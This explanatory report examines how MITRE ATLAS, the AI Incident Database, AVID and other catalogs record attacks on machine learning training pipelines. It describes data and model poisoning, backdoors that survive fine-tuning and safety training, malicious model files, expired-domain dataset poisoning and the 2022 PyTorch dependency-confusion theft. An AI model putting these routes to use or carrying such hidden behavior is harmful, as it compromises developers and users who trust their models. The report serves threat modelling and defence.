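# MITRE ATLAS case studies and AI incident catalogs as evidence of attacks on machine learning training pipelines

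## What is a training pipeline, and who records attacks on it?

A machine learning model is a program whose behavior comes mostly from data rather than from rules someone wrote. To train one, a developer runs an algorithm that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. The training pipeline consists of the data, the training code, the software packages that code depends on, and the computers and storage used. A pipeline attack compromises one of these parts. In the more familiar kind of attack on AI, by contrast, someone only sends inputs to a finished model, for instance to get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions.

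Several public catalogs record attacks on AI systems or flaws in AI software. The best known is probably MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attack methods and cases run by the American non-profit MITRE. Such catalogs can provide evidence for a threat model, which is a structured account of who might attack a system, how, and to what effect. The conclusions they support depend on what each record represents, which varies greatly between catalogs.

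### The stages of a pipeline

Data collection comes first. For a large language model, most of the data is text from the web, where an attacker can plant text without breaking into anything. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes one such attack on datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses. The attacker buys some of the listed domains and replaces the pages, so anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's content.

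The taxonomy's example of a language model pipeline is OpenAI's InstructGPT. The developer trains a base model on a large amount of low-quality internet text, then fine-tunes it (trains it further) on a small set of ideal answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Many people may contribute data to the later steps, and any of them could deliberately contribute bad data. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes that developers keep fine-tuning a model on data from its daily operation. In that case, an ordinary user of the product can add data to the training set.

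The data then goes into a data store. Developers often keep it all in one place so that training jobs can fetch it efficiently, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, NCSC-NZ's edition of guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first issued with foreign partner agencies. An attacker who gets into the store can copy the whole dataset, or edit examples and labels after the developer has checked them.

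The next part of the pipeline is the training code and its dependencies, which are packages that other people wrote and the developer installs. A malicious version of one package runs with all the permissions of the training job, so it can read or alter the training data or change the learning algorithm. Vassilev and colleagues give the random number generator as an example of a component an attacker might modify, and few people would think to inspect it.

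The training code runs on a compute cluster, a group of machines that in most large projects have GPUs, processors suited to the arithmetic of training. An intruder can steal passwords and keys from the cluster, interfere with the training run, or use the expensive hardware for other work. A developer who rents the machines must also trust the provider.

As it runs, a training job saves the model's weights to disk in files called checkpoints. Anyone who copies the final file has the model, and an attacker with write access can alter the weights. Some file formats can also carry code that runs when a user loads the file.

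The last stage is the model registry, where colleagues or the public download the finished model. An attacker with write access can replace a good version with a malicious one, and on a public platform an attacker can upload a malicious model under an attractive name. NCSC-NZ cites 2025 research in which malicious model files repeatedly appeared on popular sharing platforms and security checks failed to flag them. Many other pipelines start from a registry, since developers commonly fine-tune someone else's model. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove hidden behavior. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which such behavior survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

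Other sources divide the pipeline differently, which affects any count of attacks by component. The joint guidance lists five components: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) lists seven "data components", including model weights and software development kits. A tampered development kit would therefore count as a data problem in the Atlantic Council's scheme and as a software problem in nearly every other.

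### What NIST means by poisoning and by a supply-chain attack

NIST's taxonomy is the closest the field has to common definitions. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on November 9, 2026, with comments open until December 18. The draft centers on attacks on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, and it uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI". Until NIST finalizes the draft, the March 2025 edition remains the latest final version.

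In that edition poisoning is any adversarial attack during the training stage. In data poisoning, the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. In model poisoning, the adversary controls the model and its parameters. The taxonomy also sorts poisoning by aim:

- Availability poisoning makes the model worse at everything. The drop usually shows up in the accuracy figures that developers watch anyway.
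- Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs.
- Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to respond to a trigger. In the classic demonstration from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, after which the classifier put any image with the patch into the class they had picked.

Supply-chain attacks are harder to define. Vassilev and colleagues note that AI, as software, inherits the weaknesses of the software supply chain and adds new dependencies such as collected data, third-party models and plugins. They then restrict their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the underlying platforms to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. That scope is reasonable for NIST, but it leaves a large gap for someone counting pipeline attacks. For example, a thief who logs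 in to a cluster with a stolen password and copies the weights has attacked the pipeline without exploiting the statistical nature of machine learning. A broad definition of supply-chain compromise is therefore more useful, in which an attacker reaches a victim through something the victim takes from others, such as a package, a dataset, a container image (a ready-made bundle of software) or a model file.

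The labels also overlap. A poisoned public dataset is both data poisoning and a supply-chain attack. The 2025 text discusses data poisoning in its supply-chain chapter, but the index at the front lists only model poisoning under that heading. Kiribuchi and colleagues complain that model poisoning has three separate identifiers, depending on the type of system and the attacker's objective. They map their single category of data poisoning to five entries in NIST's taxonomy and five in ATLAS. Someone who counts labels instead of events could therefore count one attack five times.

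### A flaw, a demonstration, an attack and a harm

Catalogs mix four things that a threat modeler needs to distinguish. To see the difference, suppose a free data-loading library unpacks image archives and passes the images to a training job. The library also runs any code it finds in an archive's settings file without checking it.

That flaw is a vulnerability. It exists from the day the flawed code is released, even if no one has noticed it, and a report of it shows only that the code contains a mistake.

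A security researcher builds an archive whose settings file swaps the labels on some of the images as they load. She trains a small model on her own machine and confirms that it learns the wrong labels. This is a demonstration, which proves that the attack route works under her conditions but harms nobody.

Some months later a criminal uploads a similar archive to a public dataset site. A company training a model to spot cracked brake discs downloads it, and the code runs inside the company's cluster. This is an attack by a real adversary on a victim who did not agree to take part.

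If the company notices and retrains the model, the only result may be some wasted work. If it doesn't, the model passes cracked discs, a car fails to stop and somebody gets hurt. That injury meets an incident database's definition of harm.

None of the four guarantees the next, and they can happen in a different order. The criminal might find the flaw before any researcher does. Cracked discs might also get through because a contractor mislabeled the photographs by mistake, which would be a harm without an attack. The joint guidance sensibly lists low-quality data as a supply-chain risk but assigns it no NIST attack identifier, since nobody intended it.

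Some publications are hard to classify as either research or records of attacks. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. Microsoft published the article as research, and a careful count would include it as an attack only if there were an identifiable victim. NCSC-NZ, citing joint reporting by cyber agencies, says that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but its short case study names no victim, date or method. The word "incident" is also ambiguous. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 participants, uses it both for cyberattacks on AI systems and for harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

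### Theft, misuse of compute, and tampering

Attacks by real adversaries also differ in what the adversary does after getting in. Once the criminal's code is running in the brake company's cluster, it could copy the photographs, the weights or the company's cloud passwords. This is theft, and it doesn't change the trained model. The code could also mine cryptocurrency on the GPUs, a misuse of compute that raises the company's bill and may delay the model. Or it could swap the labels. Only this last act is tampering, which means changing data, code or weights in a way that alters what the trained model does.

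The distinction matters because most readers take "attack on a training pipeline" to mean tampering, while the phrase covers all three. A hundred cases of cryptocurrency mining on GPU clusters would be good evidence that clusters are badly secured, but weak evidence that anyone is planting backdoors, which takes a different motive and more skill.

Some cases are hard to classify. A model file that steals passwords when a user loads it has been modified, but the model inside may work perfectly, so the case belongs under theft. Theft can also help with later tampering, since an attacker who has read the data, code or weights can design a stronger attack. Often a report shows only that an intruder had access. The intruder could then have done any of the three, so the correct entry is "unknown".

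### The catalogs and their units

Besides ATLAS, the catalogs include the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which collects weaknesses of AI systems. The bug bounty platform huntr pays people who report vulnerabilities in machine learning software. Many of these reports receive a CVE, a public identifier for a software vulnerability. A CVE does not imply that anyone has exploited the vulnerability.

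| Kind of catalog | Example | Unit it counts | Its likely entry in the brake disc case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack knowledge base | MITRE ATLAS | A technique, or a case study of one attack or demonstration | The researcher's demonstration, the criminal's attack, or both |
| Incident database | AI Incident Database | An event in which AI was involved in harm or nearly so | The crash |
| AI vulnerability database | AVID | A weakness or failure of an AI system | The model's failure on cracked discs |
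| Bug bounty and CVE | huntr, CVE | A reported flaw in a piece of software | The flaw in the library |

The brake disc case could thus produce five records from one mistake in one library. It could as easily produce only the CVE, if the company did not disclose the attack and nobody traced the crash back to the training data. There would still be only one CVE if the criminal's archive also compromised two hundred other companies.

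### Why a count of records is not a base rate

A base rate is how often an event happens among all the systems to which it could happen. For a threat model the useful figure would be something like the chance that a given training pipeline suffers tampering within a year. A catalog supplies none of this directly. Leaving duplicate records aside, the number of records R that a catalog gains in a year is roughly

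R = N × p × c

where N is the number of pipelines in the world, p is the average number of attacks per pipeline in a year, and c is the catalog's coverage, the share of attacks that end up in it. The reader of a catalog sees only R.

Suppose a catalog gains 12 records in a year and there are 10,000 pipelines. If the catalog captures half of all attacks, there were 24 attacks, a rate of 0.24 percent. If it captures one in a hundred, there were 1,200, a rate of 12 percent. If it captures half but there are 200,000 pipelines, the rate is 0.012 percent. The highest of these hypothetical rates is a thousand times the lowest, yet all three are consistent with the same 12 records. A rising count is also ambiguous, because more pipelines or more diligent reporting would raise it just as more attacks would.

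The catalog holds nine thefts and one case of tampering, but this shows that theft is more common only if the catalog captures about the same share of each. If it captures 30 percent of thefts and 2 percent of tampering, there were 30 thefts and 50 cases of tampering. Unequal coverage is quite plausible because stolen data may turn up for sale and stolen compute turns up on a bill, whereas a model with a good backdoor performs normally until someone uses the trigger.

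Surveys at least have a known number of respondents, so they can give a rate. NCSC-NZ guidance mentions a survey in which a majority of organizations had experienced AI-related data leaks, though that result depends on who chose to answer and what they counted as a leak. On poisoning, the guidance says only that research in 2025 found "several organisations" had been victims. It doesn't give the number studied, and several victims would be alarming among twenty organizations but not among five thousand.

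A single well-documented attack is still enough to show that people attack training pipelines. A category with no recorded cases is much weaker evidence that nobody uses that kind of attack, particularly for backdoors, which victims may never discover.

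## How does MITRE ATLAS record an attack?

MITRE already ran ATT&CK, a knowledge base of the methods intruders use against ordinary computer networks, when it began collecting attacks on machine learning. The first version of ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) came out in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. MITRE built it with Microsoft and contributors from other companies and universities, according to CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS*. MITRE relaunched it under its current name in 2021, and the old repository, *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, now opens with a notice directing readers to the new site.

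ATLAS takes its structure from ATT&CK, in which an analyst breaks an intrusion into steps and gives each step a goal and a method from a fixed list. This lets analysts compare intrusions with different victims and tools. ATLAS is a better starting point than NIST's taxonomy for counting pipeline attacks because it also covers ordinary break-ins, which NIST leaves to other taxonomies. For example, ATLAS has entries for both logging in with a stolen password and poisoning a dataset.

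### Growth since 2021

According to MITRE's release notes, *June 2021* (2021), ATLAS had 13 case studies at its launch. It had 15 a few months later (MITRE, *October 2021*, 2021) and 33 by the September 2025 release (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). In the official data file for July 2026 (MITRE, *ATLAS*, 2026), the cases run from AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0067, which makes 68 if MITRE skipped no numbers. MITRE now publishes a release every month, so the total has probably risen since.

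MITRE added 20 cases in the first 51 months and about 35 in the next ten, roughly nine times the earlier pace. MITRE also put more effort into finding and writing up cases in the second period, so the faster pace doesn't show that attacks became nine times as common. Some of the new records also describe fairly old events. MITRE added the five highest-numbered cases on July 31, 2026, but four of them date from 2025.

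All five are also exercises, meaning demonstrations by researchers. Popular guides to ATLAS tend to obscure this. CyberDefenders calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals", and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* says that they document real-world attacks. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counted "57 real-world case studies" partway through the catalog's growth. The systems in an exercise may well be real, but someone relying on these descriptions could assume that criminals or spies carried out every recorded attack.

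### What a record contains

The data file is plain text in a format that programs can also read. It has four main kinds of entry:

- A tactic is an adversary's goal, such as Initial Access (getting into the system) or Exfiltration (getting data out). There are 16.
- A technique is a way to reach a goal, such as Training Data Poisoning. Many techniques have narrower sub-techniques.
- A mitigation is a measure that can stop a technique from working, such as limiting the release of model files.
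- A case study is an account of one attack or demonstration.

Each case study has a free-text description and a set of fields. The table shows the fields for AML.CS0015, the compromise of a pre-release version of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models.

| Field | What it holds | PyTorch record |
|---|---|---|
| type | Incident or Exercise | Incident |
| actor | Who carried it out | Unknown |
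| target | The system or organization attacked | PyTorch |
| reporter | Who reported it | PyTorch |
| date | One date for the event | December 25, 2022 |
| date-granularity | Whether the date is good to the day, month or year | Day |
| references | Published sources | PyTorch's statement and an article by BleepingComputer |
| created-date and modified-date | When MITRE created and last edited the record | February 3, 2022, and March 14, 2025 |

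An ATLAS record has no field for the number of victims, the size of the loss, whether the attacker changed a trained model, or how confident MITRE is in the account. These details appear only in the prose description, if at all, where they can easily be garbled. ShadowRay, for example, was a campaign against exposed clusters running Ray, a framework for spreading AI work across many machines. The July 2026 file gives the value of the compromised machines themselves as nearly $1 billion. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), a post by MITRE staff, gives almost the same figure for what the hijacked machines and compute time cost users. These are different quantities, and the record has no structured loss figure to check them against.

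The date field is also used inconsistently. In the PyTorch record, it holds the first day of the attack, and the end date appears only in the description. The record of a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, a tool that runs an AI agent on software projects, is dated June 5, 2026. Microsoft published its research that day, more than five weeks after reporting the flaw to Anthropic. A chart of ATLAS cases by year would therefore mix attack dates with publication dates.

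A separate part of the file lists the steps of an attack. Each step links the case to one technique and one tactic, and has a short description, a step number and the number of the next step. MITRE records the tactic for each step because one technique can serve several goals. For example, it files the technique Evade AI Model under Defense Evasion in a case where researchers got malware past a detector made by the security company Cylance, and under Initial Access in a case where fraudsters fooled a tax system's face recognition.

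One of the older ATLAS cases concerns Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In March 2016, users of the forum 4chan coordinated to send Tay abusive messages until it produced similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. MITRE files the poisoning step under Persistence, the tactic for keeping a foothold in a system. Someone who looked for poisoning only under Impact, which covers manipulating and destroying AI systems, would miss this case.

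### The maturity grades

In September 2025 MITRE began to grade each technique by the evidence for its use. MITRE defines three grades:

- Feasible means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated means that it has worked in a red team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized means that a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident against an AI-enabled system.

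These are the July 2026 grades for the techniques that matter most to training pipelines:

| Technique | Grade | Grades of its sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning | Realized | It has none |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts | Realized | Models, AI Agent Tools: Realized. Datasets: Demonstrated |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise | Realized | AI Software, Data, Model, AI Agent Tool: Realized. Container Registry: Demonstrated. Hardware: Feasible |
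| Manipulate AI Model | Realized | Embed Malware: Realized. Poison AI Model, Modify AI Model Architecture, Modify Prompt Construction Logic: Demonstrated |

A technique's grade records the strongest kind of evidence for it, not how often it is used. MITRE's definition requires only one incident for Realized, so Tay alone would be enough to give Training Data Poisoning that grade, even if nobody had poisoned anything in the ten years since. A threat modeler who reads "Realized" as "common" is in effect inferring a base rate from a single event.

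The grades of the broad techniques can also mislead about what kind of attack has occurred. Manipulate AI Model is graded Realized, but its only Realized sub-technique is Embed Malware, in which the attacker hides ordinary malicious code in a model file and the model itself may work as expected. Poison AI Model, which covers changing the weights so that the model behaves differently, is only Demonstrated. The broad grade therefore rests on attacks of the kind that usually ends in theft, and the evidence that adversaries have altered models' behavior is weaker.

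MITRE has separate entries for publishing a poisoned dataset, acquiring it through the supply chain, and training a model on it. It grades the first as Demonstrated and the other two as Realized. The grades probably differ because data can reach a training set without anyone publishing a dataset, as tweets did with Tay. The supply-chain entry also covers datasets that carry conventional malware. If this explanation is right, MITRE had no incident on file in which an adversary published a poisoned dataset for others to train on, which is probably what most people imagine when they hear "data poisoning". MITRE only created the entry for publishing datasets in July 2026, so the grade could change once someone has checked older cases against it.

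ATLAS also labels the purchase of expired web domains as Demonstrated. NIST's taxonomy includes this as an attack on lists of web addresses. In the ATLAS case study, researchers examined ten popular datasets and found that enough expired domains were for sale to carry out a poisoning attack on each.

Some ATLAS entries overlap, and their grades can differ. ATLAS includes a 2025 incident in which model files on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, opened a remote connection for the attacker when a user loaded them. The incident fits Embed Malware, which MITRE grades Realized. It also seems to fit a newer entry for taking over a machine with a malicious AI artifact, which MITRE grades Feasible, the lowest grade. A low grade on one entry therefore doesn't establish that an attack is only theoretical, since a neighboring entry may cover the same attack and have a higher grade.

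### How a case gets in

Anyone can propose a case study. In March 2022, MITRE added a form to its website that produced a correctly formatted file, which the submitter then emailed to the ATLAS team for review and feedback. MITRE's *March 2022* (2022) lists three conditions for a case. The attack must exploit a vulnerability that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine learning system. The system must be in production or commercial use. The submitter must have permission to share the information and must have followed responsible disclosure, the practice of telling the affected company before the public.

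Both exercises and crimes can meet these conditions. The permission requirement probably favors exercises, since researchers decide whether to publish their own work, while employees of a breached company need approval from managers and lawyers. For example, the security company Trend Micro submitted AML.CS0028, a case about container registries, where developers store container images. Its researchers found more than 8,000 misconfigured private registries open to the internet, about 70 percent of which also allowed outsiders to write to them. The registries contained over 1,000 distinct AI models. An attacker could have replaced those models, but MITRE labels the case an exercise, and it includes no actual replacement.

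Since June 2024, much of the new material has come through Secure AI, a project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The center is a privately funded non-profit whose member companies take part in the research. Participants in the first phase included Microsoft, Intel, JPMorgan Chase and security vendors such as CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer. Colter and colleagues write that the team chose cases "based on real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises". Research on the new cases also led the team to change the list of techniques, for example by adding the purchase of web domains.

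The project also set up a second channel, the AI Incident Sharing initiative, which is easy to confuse with the public catalog. MITRE (2024) invited anyone to submit an incident through a website. It shares the data in anonymized form with a community of trusted contributors, which the submitter's organization may be able to join. A company can therefore report a poisoned training run to MITRE without a public case study appearing. This may well be the right design, as few companies would report anything otherwise, but it means that MITRE may know of incidents that outsiders can't find in the public catalog.

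Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank sixteen organizations for contributing to the latest phase, including five banks, a health company and technology firms. They report more than 20 new case studies, new submission workflows and a move to monthly releases. Much of the expansion concerned language models and AI agents.

The same phase produced the first Rapid Response Report, a format for analyzing major AI security events soon after they happen. MITRE also published a quick investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can carry out tasks without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) explains that the team mapped several incidents to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that the attackers relied on. The team can respond this quickly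 to attacks that become public at once, but not to a training-set backdoor that goes undiscovered for years.

### The PyTorch compromise, step by step

PyTorch's developers publish pre-release versions called nightly builds. In December 2022, the nightly build for Linux depended on a package called torchtriton, which the developers hosted on their own package index. But pip, the standard installer for Python software, gave precedence to the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public index where anyone can register an unused name. In an attack that security researchers call dependency confusion, somebody registered torchtriton on PyPI and uploaded a malicious version. Anyone who used pip to install the nightly build on Linux between December 25 and 30 got the malicious version.

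PyTorch learned of the package at about 4:40 pm GMT on December 30 and published a statement the next day (PyTorch, 2022). The package contained a program that collected the machine's name, the username and the environment variables, which are settings where developers often keep passwords and access keys. The program also read the first 1,000 files in the user's home directory and everything in the folder for SSH keys, which let their holder log in to other machines. It then sent all of this in encrypted DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up the address for a domain name.

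MITRE breaks the attack into three steps. The table sets them beside the developers' statement.

| Stage | PyTorch's statement | ATLAS record |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | A package with the same name on PyPI, to which pip gives precedence | Step 1: AI Software, under Initial Access |
| Running the code | The program runs only when someone's code imports the triton package | No step |
| Collecting data | System details, home directory files, Git settings, SSH keys | Step 2: data from the local machine, under Collection |
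| Sending it out | Encrypted DNS queries, with only files smaller than 99,999 bytes | Step 3: the same queries, under Exfiltration, without the size limit |
| Fixing it | A new name for the dependency, a dummy package on PyPI, removal of the affected builds | The renaming and removal, in the description only |

The mapping preserves well how the attacker got in and what was stolen. MITRE's list of stolen data follows the developers' list almost item by item. The first step also has a standard label, so a reader can find other cases in which the attacker got in through AI software.

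The missing import step is more serious. According to PyTorch, importing triton "requires explicit code to do and is not PyTorch's default behavior", so many people may have installed the malicious package without ever running it. The ATLAS record goes straight from installation to theft, as if everyone who installed the package had lost their files. On March 12, 2025, MITRE created a suitable sub-technique, Malicious Package, for packages that do harm when a user imports them. It last edited the PyTorch record two days later without adding it, so anyone who searches ATLAS for that sub-technique will not find this case.

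The target field lists "PyTorch", but the people who lost files were PyTorch users, and neither document includes a count of them. The number of downloads wouldn't provide that count, since a download doesn't show that anyone imported the package. The ATLAS record also omits the command that PyTorch published for checking whether a machine was affected, but it links to the statement.

MITRE lists the actor as unknown, but someone did claim responsibility. TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise* quotes a message to BleepingComputer from the owner of the domain that received the data. He wrote that he had registered the package and that "this was not intended to be malicious!" He said he had collected so much because, in earlier investigations of dependency confusion, the hostname and similar details had often not been enough to identify the victims. TechRadar's skepticism is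 reasonable, since an ethical hacker would not need SSH keys, and the program was obfuscated and used known tricks to avoid analysis in virtual machines.

"Incident" is still the right label, since the victims had not agreed to take part in research. But if the claim is true, a careless researcher carried out the best-documented dependency attack on a major AI framework, and the case is weaker evidence of what criminals want from training pipelines. Someone who read only the ATLAS fields would not know about the dispute.

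Both accounts describe a theft. None of the three steps involves changing training data or weights, and the developers' statement doesn't mention any altered models. The stolen keys might have let someone into a training cluster later, but neither document contains evidence that this happened. The attack did not exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, so it would fall outside NIST's taxonomy. It also doesn't fully meet MITRE's own 2022 conditions, because a nightly build is a development tool, not a machine learning system in production.

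The record has one plain error, a created-date of February 3, 2022, which is almost eleven months before the attack. The two preceding records have the same date, so someone may have copied it from one of them. The release notes also indicate that the date is wrong. They give ATLAS 15 case studies in March 2022, which matches the numbers AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0014 and does not include this record, AML.CS0015.

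The created-date is probably wrong for the two preceding records as well. ATLAS already had 15 cases in October 2021, so if MITRE assigned the numbers in order, both records were in the catalog months before their created-dates. ShadowRay has a created-date of March 14, 2025, although Colter and colleagues had presented it as a new case study in September 2024. The header of the July 2026 file has a modified-date of May 27, 2026, although many entries in the file are dated July 31. Comparing successive releases of the file is a more reliable way to find out when a case entered ATLAS than using the created-date.

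## What do other AI incident and vulnerability databases record?

ATLAS collects attacks on AI systems, while the other large catalogs collect harms, weaknesses or news stories and contain hardly any attacks on training pipelines. Researchers have twice searched the AI Incident Database for attacks missing from ATLAS, and neither search seems to have found any attacks on a pipeline. This is mostly because of the database's purpose, which would lead it to exclude or overlook many pipeline attacks even if they were common.

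### The AI Incident Database

The Responsible AI Collaborative stewards the AI Incident Database, according to the database's *Contact and Follow* page. In *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*, UL Research Institutes describes the Collaborative as a partnership between research organizations and says the database has gathered thousands of reports since 2018.

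*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The database's editors record what public sources allege and don't investigate every claim themselves. ATLAS instead uses "incident" for an attack that MITRE believes took place.

The two definitions also cover different events. ATLAS requires an attack, even if it causes no harm, while the AI Incident Database requires harm or near harm, whether or not an attack caused it. A contractor's labeling mistake that leads to an injury would qualify for the AI Incident Database, but a backdoor that nobody has triggered probably wouldn't. The PyTorch compromise of 2022 is a borderline case because its victims lost files, but to an ordinary malicious package, and no AI system malfunctioned.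 The database has a separate category, "issues", for potential harms, and most of the demonstrations that ATLAS calls exercises would fit better there.

The definition of "AI" is not fixed either. According to the AI Incident Database, its editors accept or reject reports using a set of rules that grows as new cases come up. Yearly counts may therefore reflect changes in the rules as well as changes in how often incidents occur.

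Anyone can submit a report, as VCU's *The AI Incident Database* (2025) notes, and most of the material comes from the press. The newest entries on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page in September 2026 give a fair idea of the contents:

- Two police officers, in California and Kansas, used a license-plate reader system to track women they knew.
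- An AI tool that transcribes medical appointments added false drug use to an Australian patient's record.
- A man in Florida allegedly made sexual images of a former neighbor.
- A man reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack on children in Zürich.

The sources were a district attorney's press release and four news outlets. No one attacked an AI system in any of these cases. The news report on the Kansas officer was almost four years old when it entered the database, so an entry's date doesn't reliably show when the event happened.

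Incident numbers had reached 1697 by then, which is an upper limit on the total because editors may have skipped or merged some. VCU put the total at more than 1,200 in November 2025, which suggests that the database gained several hundred incidents in ten months. The identifiers of news reports had reached 7977, or between four and five reports for each incident. Editors can group substantially similar events as "variants" of one incident, because indexing every event separately would take too much time.

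A keyword search gives a rough idea of how many entries concern training data, code or storage. For *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025), Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues searched the database for words such as "attack" and got 254 results from 2018 to 2024. Only 18 fitted a technique in ATLAS or ATT&CK, and removing duplicates left 12. None of the 12 appears from its title to be an attack on a training pipeline.

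The database contains at least one pipeline attack, the Tay case of 2016 (Incident 6), which the search missed because it happened two years before the search period began. The search could also have missed reports that mention "poisoned" data or a "breach" but never an "attack". Still, if the database held dozens of pipeline attacks, a search like this should have found some.

### AVID

AVID, run by the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, covers failures of models, datasets and whole AI systems, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Its taxonomy has branches for security, ethics and performance, so a language model that completes sentences with gender stereotypes can have an entry alongside a poisoned dataset.

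AVID keeps two kinds of record. A vulnerability record describes a general type of system failure, and a report documents one example of that failure, ideally in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. This design suits developers who want to test their own models, but it is less useful for counting attacks, because an automated testing tool can produce many reports about one model in an afternoon with no adversary involved.

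The security branch has categories for data poisoning and supply-chain compromise, which makes AVID easier to search for pipeline problems than the AI Incident Database. But a record in one of those categories may describe a weakness rather than an attack. Researchers and developers can submit entries. Some early entries appear to be ATLAS case studies under new numbers, so they add no evidence beyond what is already in ATLAS.

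### The OECD monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is still in beta and collects its entries automatically from news coverage. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The monitor includes both, so it might count a news story warning of poisoned datasets as a hazard even if nobody had poisoned any.

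Users can filter the entries by country, industry, type of harm, affected group, business function, and the task and autonomy of the AI system. No filter separates attacks from accidents, or training from later use. The closest options are probably the principle "Robustness & digital security" and the business function "ICT management and information security", but both would also return many ordinary hacks and malfunctions. Users could search for "data poisoning" instead, but the results would mostly reflect how often journalists use the phrase.

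The OECD says that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention, but that their share of all AI news has fallen. Neither trend measures the rate of incidents per AI system. The share is calculated from the number of news stories about AI, so more coverage of AI investment would lower it even if each system were as likely to have an incident as before.

Automated collection doesn't need an editor to find each story, but it still misses incidents that no one has written about, such as an intrusion after which a company quietly retrains its model.

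### Attacks made with AI

Some newer lists do not fill this gap, despite their titles. *AI Hacking Incidents*, for example, records attacks in which the attacker used AI, rather than attacks on AI. On November 17, 2026, it had 289 entries: 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to that date. In one entry, from January 2024, criminals used a deepfake video call to defraud the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong, without tampering with a training pipeline.

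The two categories can overlap. For example, a criminal could ask a language model to write a malicious package, then use the package to break into a training cluster. The list also has several cases of "LLMjacking", in which attackers use stolen credentials to run language models at someone else's expense. This is theft of computing, but it usually involves access to finished models, not to the clusters that train them. Treating the growth from 5 to 177 as a trend in pipeline attacks would be a large mistake.

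The list is nevertheless worth a look for how it handles evidence, which ATLAS records lack a field for. It has three grades:

| Grade | Evidence that the attacker used AI | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The model provider, the victim, a government or the primary investigator states it, with evidence such as recovered prompts | 146 |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers it from traces such as the style of the code | 110 |
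| Suspected | It is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim | 33 |

The grades measure confidence that AI was used, so they would need new definitions to apply to pipeline attacks. For instance, analysts could grade the evidence that an attacker altered a model separately from the evidence that the attacker gained access.

The compilers also count the independent publishers for each entry. Only 57 entries have two or more, 201 have one, and the compilers know of the other 31 only through an incident database. They warn that the totals show "what got noticed and written up". The same is true of every catalog discussed here, though few include such a plain warning.

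### Two attempts to join the catalogs

Combining catalogs should give a fuller picture if each captures a different part of the record. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) combined ATLAS, the AI Incident Database and research papers. Tidjon and Khomh also worked on the larger study by Foundjem and colleagues, which appeared in December 2025. The later study reuses much of the earlier one, so the two are not independent.

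The earlier paper reports 89 "real-world" attack scenarios in total. Its introduction to the method lists 15 from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 13 from the literature, which adds up to 88. The 13 is a mistake, since a later passage and the table of papers both give 14, which brings the total to 89.

A bigger problem is that few of the AI Incident Database records remained after a closer reading. The table shows how many were left at each stage, starting with the first search.

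| Step | Tidjon and Khomh | Foundjem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years searched | 2018–2022 | 2018–2024 |
| Search results | 64 (60 without duplicates) | 254 |
| Results that fit an ATLAS or ATT&CK technique | 13 | 18 |
| Distinct records kept | 8 | 12 |
| Attacks on a training pipeline, judging by title | 0 | 0 |
| Cases taken from ATLAS | 15 | 26 |
| Items taken from the literature | 14 | 55 |
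| Stated total | 89 | 93 |

Tidjon and Khomh included all 60 in their total of 89 scenarios, although they could analyze only 8 of them. Their main table therefore has 37 rows (15, 8 and 14). They report that "ML Attack Staging", the tactic of preparing an attack on a model, occurs 30 times across the 89 scenarios, which would be about a third. All 30 are among the 37 rows, so the tactic appears in 81 percent of the scenarios they analyzed.

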